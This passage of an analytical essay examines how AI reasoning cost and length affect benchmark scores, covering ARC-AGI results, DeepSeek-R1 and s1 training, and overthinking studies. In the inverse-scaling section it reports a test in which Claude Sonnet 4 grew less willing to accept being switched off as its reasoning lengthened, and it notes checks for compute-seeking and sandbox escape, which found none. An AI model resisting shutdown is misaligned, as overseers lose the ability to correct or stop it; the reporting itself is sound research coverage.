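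Scores also seem to level off as compute increases. The larger run left about 9% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles unsolved, although ARC Prize describes those puzzles as straightforward for people. Some may have been beyond the preview at any affordable number of attempts. ARC Prize's *Results* page has since listed ten much stronger models, released between June and November 2026, that scored exactly 98.5% on the semi-private puzzles, and none that scored higher. A likely explanation for the identical scores is that one or two puzzles contain a mistake or have more than one reasonable answer. If so, no amount of compute would reliably gain the last 1.5 points.

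### How the price of 88% fell

Ord made his forecast in January 2025, when the estimate for the larger run was still $3,000 a puzzle. He compared it with the $3 it would cost to have an untrained person solve one, a gap of a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI's estimates suggested that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that compute was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these make costs fall about fourfold a year. Five years of that is

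4⁵ = 1,024

so Ord expected a machine to match the price of a person around 2030. He acknowledged considerable uncertainty, including whether progress in inference would be faster or slower than the progress in training that Epoch had measured. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% at a human price in less than six years.

It took about 16 months.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Cheaper than the larger o3 run by a factor of |
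|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | 6,800 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 | about 230,000 |

The December 2025 figures come from a post by ARC Prize that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *GPT-5.2*. ARC Prize had switched to o3-pro's price the day before. The improvement would have been about 260-fold using its original estimate of $3,000, and nearly 3,000-fold using the o1-pro price, so the "390X" in the post depends heavily on the estimated price of a model that was never on sale. Ord's forecast is wrong under all three estimates. The June figure, from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is well below $3 a puzzle and less than a thousandth of the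 lowest estimate for o3. By the end of July, the price had fallen to two cents, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

Matching the smaller o3 run's score became cheap earlier. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at 49 cents a puzzle, about a fiftieth of the current cost estimate for o3.

Most of the early fall in cost came from using fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, about twice the price that ARC Prize now applies to the o3 preview. At that rate, $11.64 per puzzle pays for at most 69,000 output tokens, whereas the larger o3 run used 57 million per puzzle. The preview used only slightly fewer than 69,000 on a single attempt. Unless OpenAI did a lot of work that it didn't charge for, a better model had replaced about a thousand attempts with the equivalent of one.

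The shape of the curve helps explain this. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5.3 points, a modest improvement in the model can replace a very large increase in compute. With six attempts, a model that scored 12 points more than the preview would have matched the 1,024-attempt run for $26. In his calculation, Ord treated progress as a steady reduction in the compute needed for a fixed result, but the newer models came closer to raising the whole curve, a kind of progress he rated more highly.

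Some of the fall may be specific to the benchmark. The public puzzles have been online for years, and developers have had a strong incentive to train on similar material. ARC Prize concedes that the semi-private puzzles may leak over time because it sends them to outside companies, although it requires those companies not to keep the data. Retail prices also depend on each company's margins, so comparing an OpenAI price with a DeepSeek price doesn't show how much computation each model used. But the fall was by a factor of 230,000, so Ord's five-year estimate would still be much too slow even after large corrections.

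The last few points remain expensive compared with the ones before them. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 4.8 at four levels of effort.

| Effort | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Cost of each additional puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | $7 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | $26 |
| Maximum | 92.5% | $2.33 | $258 |

The last two steps are half a point each, which on 100 puzzles could easily be chance. Still, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the scores of models tested at several levels of reasoning usually flatten toward a limit as thinking time increases. Between 2024 and 2026, the price of each additional puzzle solved at the expensive end of the curve fell from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred.

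### ARC-AGI-2 and the same money for a higher score

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to beat ARC-AGI-1 and introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules are harder to find. A puzzle may combine several rules, or give some of its shapes a symbolic meaning. ARC Prize tried each puzzle on two to ten members of the public with no special training, and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder.

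In December 2024, ARC Prize predicted that the o3 preview might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with high compute. The released o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting, which cost $1.22 per puzzle. At medium, it scored 2.9% and cost $2.52 per puzzle, or about $87 per puzzle solved.

Over the next year, the best-known models solved far more puzzles at about the same cost per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the top commercial model it had verified, at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 reached 72.1% for $2.74. At its medium setting it scored 71.7% for $2.39, so the step up from medium cost about $85 for each additional puzzle solved.

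The price fell on ARC-AGI-2 as well. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 62.2% for $1.68 a puzzle. Two months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for four cents. ARC-AGI-2 was barely sixteen months old by then, which is some evidence that ARC-AGI-1 had not become cheap only because developers had years to prepare for it. But developers could prepare for the newer test too, because ARC Prize publishes 1,000 training puzzles for it. Poetiq, a company whose software guides other developers' models through the puzzles, reached 75% with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a similar doubt about that result from an observer, who objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI.

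By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the highest score on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives no costs.

### Games at hundreds of dollars each

High spending returned with ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels.

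The scoring discourages brute force. For each level, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the system earns

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% of the credit for that level. Making a thousand clumsy attempts is therefore no use, at least if they take place inside the game.

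A game also uses far more tokens than a puzzle, because the model must repeatedly read the screen and choose a move. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In June 2026 the record was 1.5%, set by Opus 4.8, which played 55 games for slightly more than $10,000, or over $180 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. That is less than $18 for a completed game.

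OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed the scores in September 2026, but not the scale of the spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense it when it gets too long.

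| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On ARC-AGI-1, runs that used more compute scored higher and cost more. Here the maximum-effort run was the cheapest in both columns, and in the standard harness it also scored highest. A likely reason is that a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves. ARC Prize similarly observed that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The reasoning setting controls how much the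 model thinks at each step, which is a poor guide to how much it thinks in total over a long task.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. On games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again at every move. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, retaining and condensing the reasoning raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

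This makes some popular comparisons misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, while Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, about nineteen times what ARC Prize paid a person for finishing one. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives later scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. The page does not separate scores by harness, but its GPT-6 figure matches the Provider Adapter result.

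### Who set the limits

OpenAI chose to run 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and stopped spending when they were complete. In most other ARC-AGI tests, ARC Prize's rules have limited the budget. The organisation adopted these rules in 2024, arguing in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that without them, anyone with a data centre could solve ARC-AGI-1 by having a program search through combinations of simple grid operations. A high score might then reflect the entrant's budget more than the method.

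The strictest limit applies to the annual contest on Kaggle, where entries have had a compute budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle. To win that year's grand prize, an entry had to reach 85% at about $2.50 a puzzle. For commercial models, ARC Prize allows $10,000 for a single run and does not average scores over repeated runs. The larger o3 run cost $456,000, about 46 times the limit, and never qualified for the leaderboard. Independent developers who submit a record-breaking system can recover only up to $2,500 of their costs, which gives them a reason to spend less.

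Long games have made these rules hard to apply. After Opus 4.8 went over $10,000 in June, ARC Prize announced a fixed maximum cost for each game. It had also changed its instructions to the models, but decided against retesting six earlier ones because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Three months later, each of the twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000. Their total cost was about $358,000 at list prices, not far below that of the larger o3 run. ARC Prize published the results anyway and did not explain the exception in its policy or its report on Astra.

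These tests provide little evidence about compute-seeking, because in most of them the models could only answer puzzles or make moves in a game. In a separate setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. Astra wrote maze solvers, search programs and small code libraries for particular games. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of the sandbox.

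## DeepSeek-R1, s1 and how models learn to think longer

In the larger ARC-AGI-1 run, OpenAI had the o3 preview make 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and the model wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt. OpenAI has published little about how it trained its models to reason at such length, but DeepSeek has published much more about its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of two models, R1-Zero and R1. Nature published a version of the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero shows more clearly where long reasoning comes from, because DeepSeek trained it to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

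### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find. It gave the model only a template with instructions to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

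Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gave each answer a reward. For a mathematics question, it compared the final result with the known one. For a programming question, it ran the code on test cases. Answers also earned a reward for using the markers correctly.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
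4. The training software adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of the better answers more likely and the tokens of the worse ones less likely.

The comparison within each group gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The strength and direction of the adjustment depend on the answer's advantage,

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

where *r* is the answer's reward. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer earns 1, and all 16 use the markers correctly. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. An older method, PPO, uses a second model of similar size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO saves that computation by using the group's average.

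Nothing in the reward depended on how long an answer was, and the program did not judge the reasoning.

Training lasted 10,400 steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among 16 answers. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and its reasoning eventually reached thousands of tokens. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On the top difficulty level of the MATH benchmark, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training, then became much more frequent after step 8,000.

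R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 first on thousands of readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 more examples, and finally with reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME.

### Why the answers grew longer

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, but this does not by itself show that the model learned a preference for using more compute. Guo and colleagues come close to claiming that it did when they write that the growth in thinking time was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

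But DeepSeek made at least one external change, which was to cut answers off at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and then double the limit to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in accuracy and answer length at that step to the higher limit. Answers that hit the old limit had usually not reached a final result and would have earned nothing for accuracy, so the limit penalized very long reasoning. The surge in "wait" also came around this point, although DeepSeek doesn't connect the two.

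The choice of GRPO may also have mattered. Both GRPO and PPO discourage the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. PPO usually does this by subtracting a small penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty tends to grow with answer length. DeepSeek suggests that this could stop answers from getting longer. GRPO avoids the problem by applying the penalty outside the reward.

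The model had some of these habits before the training began. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it stopped to question its own work in a fair number of answers, using words such as "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero did this more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including answers written by OpenAI's models that other people had posted online.

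Reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever earned more reward. Checking a result or trying a second approach takes extra tokens, but training makes these habits more common if they turn even a few wrong answers into right ones. R1-Zero was rewarded only for right answers in the required format, with no penalty for extra tokens, so training favored even a tiny improvement in accuracy, however many tokens it took up to the limit. The resulting model can appear to prefer using more compute, although the training did not reward that directly.

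### The length bias and its correction

Liu and colleagues found another cause in the formula that turns advantages into adjustments. In the version of GRPO they examined, the formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. The total penalty for a wrong answer is therefore fixed, and the penalty per token gets smaller as the answer gets longer.

The table continues the example of 4 right answers out of 16, with answers of two lengths. The corrected version divides every answer by the same constant, 1,000 in the table.

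| Answer | Length in tokens | Adjustment per token in GRPO | Adjustment per token after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | +0.00173 | +0.00075 |
| Right | 10,000 | +0.00017 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.00006 | −0.00025 |

With the original formula, training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Among right answers, the same division favours the short ones. The formula therefore pushes the model towards shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that training only on right answers would therefore tend to shorten a model's output, and training only on wrong ones would lengthen it.

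Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

They trained a small Qwen model with each version on MATH questions. In both cases, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose, much as R1-Zero's had. With ordinary GRPO, the answers kept getting longer after the improvement in reward had slowed, but with the correction their length stopped increasing. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the correction was about as accurate as the other, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A small Llama model showed a similar pattern.

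So some of the growth in length accompanied better reasoning, and some was a side effect of the formula that didn't improve the answers. Liu and colleagues found the same fault in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, which divided by answer length even though PPO's own formula doesn't call for it.

It is unclear how much this explains about R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero, which is hundreds of times larger than the models in their comparison. They took the formula from the paper that introduced GRPO, but the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. If DeepSeek's software followed the printed formula, R1-Zero would not have had this bias.

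### Longer answers to harder questions

R1 thinks longer on harder questions. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the easier ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a question like 1 + 1, it tends to use fewer than 100. DeepSeek describes this as something the model learned in order to succeed at difficult tasks.

Some of it probably came from the examples, however. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had another model write concise solutions to simple problems such as 1 + 1, and added them to the training data. It also left out the chain of thought for messages such as "hello". DeepSeek says R1 still reasons too much about simple questions.

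In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether models reason efficiently without being rewarded for it. They used R1, a Qwen3 reasoning model and an ordinary counterpart of each. Each model was given a set of on/off variables and a record of several trials, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. With three variables, the models mostly checked every pair in turn. With more variables, they tended to go through the trials one at a time and cross off the pairs each trial ruled out, which is often quicker. When the hidden rule was an exclusive-or, where a single trial rules out much less, the Qwen models almost never switched to this second method.

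Hu and colleagues conclude that the models weigh the benefit of a method against the computation it requires. This may overstate what the models do, because their training text is full of people solving problems efficiently, and a model could pick up those methods without weighing anything. The ordinary models also changed strategy, so the training that produces long reasoning is not needed to explain the change. But the result is evidence against the idea that the models simply favor producing more tokens, since they often switched to the quicker method when the slower one would have required the most writing.

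### s1 and the word "Wait"

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of its own. The Stanford-led group collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate Gemini's reasoning on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

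They then controlled how long the model thought with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, their program inserts the marker that ends it, followed by the words "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker when the model is about to write it and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

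The researchers tested this on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

| Model and setting | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before the training | 26.7% | 8 |
| s1, stopping when it chooses | 50.0% | 15 |
| s1, with "Wait" added twice | 53.3% | 16 |
| s1, best result, at about 7,320 thinking tokens on average | 56.7% | 17 |

The curve had flattened by the sixth time the program blocked the ending. Blocking it too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, set another limit. When the researchers instead used the prompt to allow up to 512 steps of reasoning, 12 of the 30 answers overran the window and the score dropped sharply.

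Muennighoff and colleagues call their results the first reproduction of OpenAI's test-time scaling curves, and unlike OpenAI they put token counts on the axis. Their chart joins results from two different methods in a single line. The lower points come from cutting the model off early, when it may not have finished working out the answer. Only the last three come from making it continue past the point where it would have stopped, and there the gain was two problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. A version trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more problem than s1, and the researchers put the 95% confidence interval for that difference at −13 to +20 percentage points.

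The choice of word made little difference. Adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice left the AIME score at 50.0%, one problem fewer than with "Wait". On GPQA Diamond, the science test, all three words raised the score from 57.6% to 59.6%. Blocking the ending without adding a word lowered it to 55.1%.

Better training raised scores far more than forcing a model to think longer. DeepSeek trained a model the same size as s1 on 800,000 examples written with R1's help, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME problems, 16 points above s1's best.

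Among answers that s1 ended by itself, longer ones tended to be worse. When the researchers generated answers repeatedly until one fit under a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. They suspect that the model often found the right approach immediately in short answers, but made mistakes and had to go back in long ones. A long answer can therefore be a sign of difficulty even when the extra thinking helps. Later experiments with R1 and s1 at higher budgets found cases in which the extra thinking did harm.

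### Who sets the length

The simplest way to control length, stating a token limit in the prompt, mostly fails unless a developer has trained the model to follow it. s1 stayed within such a limit in only two of five test runs because it could not count its tokens reliably. When the researchers limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them and used about the same total number of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 also does not reliably keep to a thinking budget stated in the prompt.

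Training can fix much of this if the reward depends on length as well as accuracy. In a small experiment, *Thoughtology* added a penalty for missing a target number of thinking tokens. At first the model could miss the target by 600 tokens without penalty. The researchers tightened this margin to 100 over 1,000 training steps, so that the model could learn the task before it had to meet the budget precisely. The trained model sometimes checked in writing whether its reasoning was still within the budget.

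*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) developed the idea into a general method. Its model learned to answer correctly at a length stated in the prompt, so users could smoothly trade accuracy against computation. The model controlled length better than s1's budget forcing. It also reasoned well at short lengths, and with 1.5 billion parameters it beat GPT-4o when both wrote reasoning of the same length.

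Developers have since used this method to train a full-scale Korean reasoning model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how they added the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to training questions, with *N* ranging from 1,024 to 16,384. For about 300 steps, they trained the model to match the stated length, and for another 100 they rewarded it for finishing sooner where it could.

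A length term in the reward does not have to reduce accuracy. *RPO* (2026) describes a faster form of reinforcement learning and reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters when the reward takes length into account. It recommends including a length term. CODA's savings on easy tasks also came with little loss of accuracy.

Users of commercial models usually choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview had no effort setting, but the models that ARC Prize tested in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, had several levels.

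An effort level is a looser control than a token limit. The user picks the level, but the model's training determines how many tokens it writes on a particular question. That is how Astra's maximum setting could turn out to be its cheapest on ARC-AGI-3. The operator can still set a hard limit, as DeepSeek did when it capped answers at 32,768 tokens in its tests of R1.

### Who wanted the longer answers

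R1-Zero's parameters changed along with the length of its answers, so its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% does not isolate the returns to inference compute. A comparison with GPT-4o comes closer to separating the two effects. On the 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A vote among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 did, but barely improved the score. On AIME, even a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The models differ in other ways, but more tokens alone were not enough for GPT-4o to match R1, which had learned to use them to check its work and change course.

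DeepSeek paid for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which took 512 chips about 198 hours and which it values at $202,000, not counting the base model. It also chose to double the token limit, which improved the model. Whoever runs R1 pays for the longer answers, which on those competition problems had about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's. If a developer's software divided by answer length, its customers may also be paying for long wrong answers that nobody intended. The work on length penalties suggests that developers would rather get accuracy with fewer tokens.

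None of these experiments showed a model seeking compute. In training, R1-Zero could only write text, and DeepSeek raised the length limit when its answers reached it. The experiments could not have shown whether similar training would lead a model with access to other machines to take more compute in pursuit of reward. In s1, the demand for more thinking clearly came from the researchers, whose program made the model continue when it was ready to answer.

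## Experiments in which longer reasoning stops helping

When Muennighoff's team forced s1 to keep thinking, its score on 30 exam problems rose by two problems and then levelled off. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used the same method of forcing or blocking the end of the reasoning to measure the effect of length in much more detail. They tested s1 and the model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's examples (R1-32B below). Both models answered the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 thinking tokens.

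| Thinking tokens | R1-32B | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

R1-32B gained 8.7 points when the budget doubled from 2,000 tokens to 4,000, 7.3 points when it doubled again to 8,000, and 1.1 points from the last doubling. Its score rose roughly logarithmically with the budget up to 8,000 tokens and then almost stopped rising.

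The fall after 12,000 tokens is much less certain than the flattening. On 60 problems, 0.9 points is about half a problem, and s1's loss of 1.8 points is about one. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues past the point where it helps. It wastes tokens and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which R1-32B had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct total of 220 at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198 to correct for supposed double counting. In another 16 cases it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 its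 reasoning had become repetitive.

The 80 cases are good evidence that overthinking occurs, but the researchers' counts are a poor guide to how often. They report that R1-32B lost more right answers than it gained from about 7,000 tokens onwards, with 79 losses and 24 gains from 12,000. These counts don't fit the accuracy figures. A net loss of 55 right answers cannot leave the model only half a problem worse, and its accuracy was still rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens.

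### Cutting one chain at many points

Among answers that R1-32B ended on its own, 72% of those under 4,000 tokens were correct, compared with 45% of those over 12,000. As with s1, this may be only because the longer answers were to harder problems.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested different lengths of the same reasoning. They took a finished chain, cut it at successive points, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. Across six open models and tests in mathematics, science and programming, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and by the end of the chain accuracy had fallen 9 points.

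Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers picked each peak afterwards from many noisy measurements, so accuracy at the end of a chain could never exceed it, and a lucky set of 16 answers could raise it. The gap between peak and final accuracy was 17 points on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where lucky guesses are common, and less than 2 points on MATH. The more reliable finding is that most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Among the steps that changed it, losses became more common relative to gains as the chain went on.

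The waste is hard to avoid because the best stopping point varied between reasoning chains, even when the same model was answering the same question.

### Why repeated revision levels off

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites evidence that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising what they have already written. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, show with a simple formula why revision would produce a plateau. Suppose that in each round a right answer turns wrong with probability *a*, and a wrong answer turns right with probability *b*. If the model starts with accuracy *p*₀, its accuracy after *i* rounds is

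*p*ᵢ = *L* + (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁱ (*p*₀ − *L*), where *L* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The second term shrinks with every round, so accuracy approaches *L* whatever its starting value. The table shows what happens when *a* is 5% and *b* is 10%.

| Rounds of revision | Harder questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 44% | 87% |
| 5 | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 61% | 71% |
| Limit | 67% | 67% |

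The same habit of revising helps on harder questions but lowers accuracy on easier ones. Zhou and colleagues found something similar on MATH, where R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest. The formula simplifies how real models behave, because it assumes that the chance of a change depends only on whether the current answer is right, but it does show what would raise the plateau. A model that rarely abandons right answers has a small *a*, so its accuracy levels off close to 100%.

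*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two other explanations for the downturn: the idea that every step adds another chance of error, and its own proposal that models have a limited capacity to attend to a long text.

### Tasks designed to make longer thinking worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Standard arithmetic tests did not show it, so they designed tasks that might:

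- counting questions with irrelevant material, such as "You have an apple and an orange" followed by probabilities or computer code, then a question about how many fruits there are
- predictions of a student's grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress
- logic puzzles in which many clues together determine who has which property

They also used existing questions about AI safety, including whether the model would object to being switched off.

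In one set of tests, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the other, they did not specify an amount, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

| Task | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | about 80% |
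| Counting, with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 30% |
| Accepting being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| Accepting being switched off | OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |

R1's collapse is the most dramatic result in the table, but it appeared only when R1 chose its own length. Confusion may make a model both write more and answer wrongly, so the extra length may not have caused the mistakes. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions with irrelevant mathematics also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

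The models' reasoning suggests how this happens. They tried to use every number in the question, and sometimes considered the simple answer before going back to the irrelevant material. o3 mostly resisted this, but questions worded like famous paradoxes could mislead it. With a set reasoning budget, it did better when more irrelevant sentences hid the resemblance. In the grades task, as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this.

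When the researchers set the reasoning budget, results on the logic puzzles were mixed. When the models chose their own length, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in their longer answers. Only Sonnet 4 became steadily less likely to choose answers that accepted being switched off as its reasoning got longer, and the test measured only those choices.

Gema's team chose these tasks to find failures, so the results show that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is in ordinary use. Misleading material is common in practice, though, because search tools often return irrelevant documents. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added misleading text to four existing tests and found that longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model. Without the added text, longer answers were more accurate on two of them. The paper also compared answers whose length the model determined, so the model's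 confusion could again explain part of the result.

### Longer chains compared with more attempts

When a model reasons in a single chain, it can revise a correct answer into a wrong one. Separate attempts can't overwrite one another, so coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, never falls as the number of attempts grows.

Hariri and colleagues released a dataset of 1.4 million attempts that covers both kinds of scaling. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of effort on 186 competition problems, with 80 attempts at each. A second model then scored every attempt without seeing the correct answer.

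| Effort | At least one of 80 attempts right | Highest-scored attempt right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
| High | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |

Between medium and high effort, coverage (the number of problems gpt-oss could solve in 80 attempts) rose by only three, but the system submitted eleven more right answers. The longer chains seem to have made right answers more common or easier for the scorer to recognise. Coverage alone therefore understates the benefit of high effort here.

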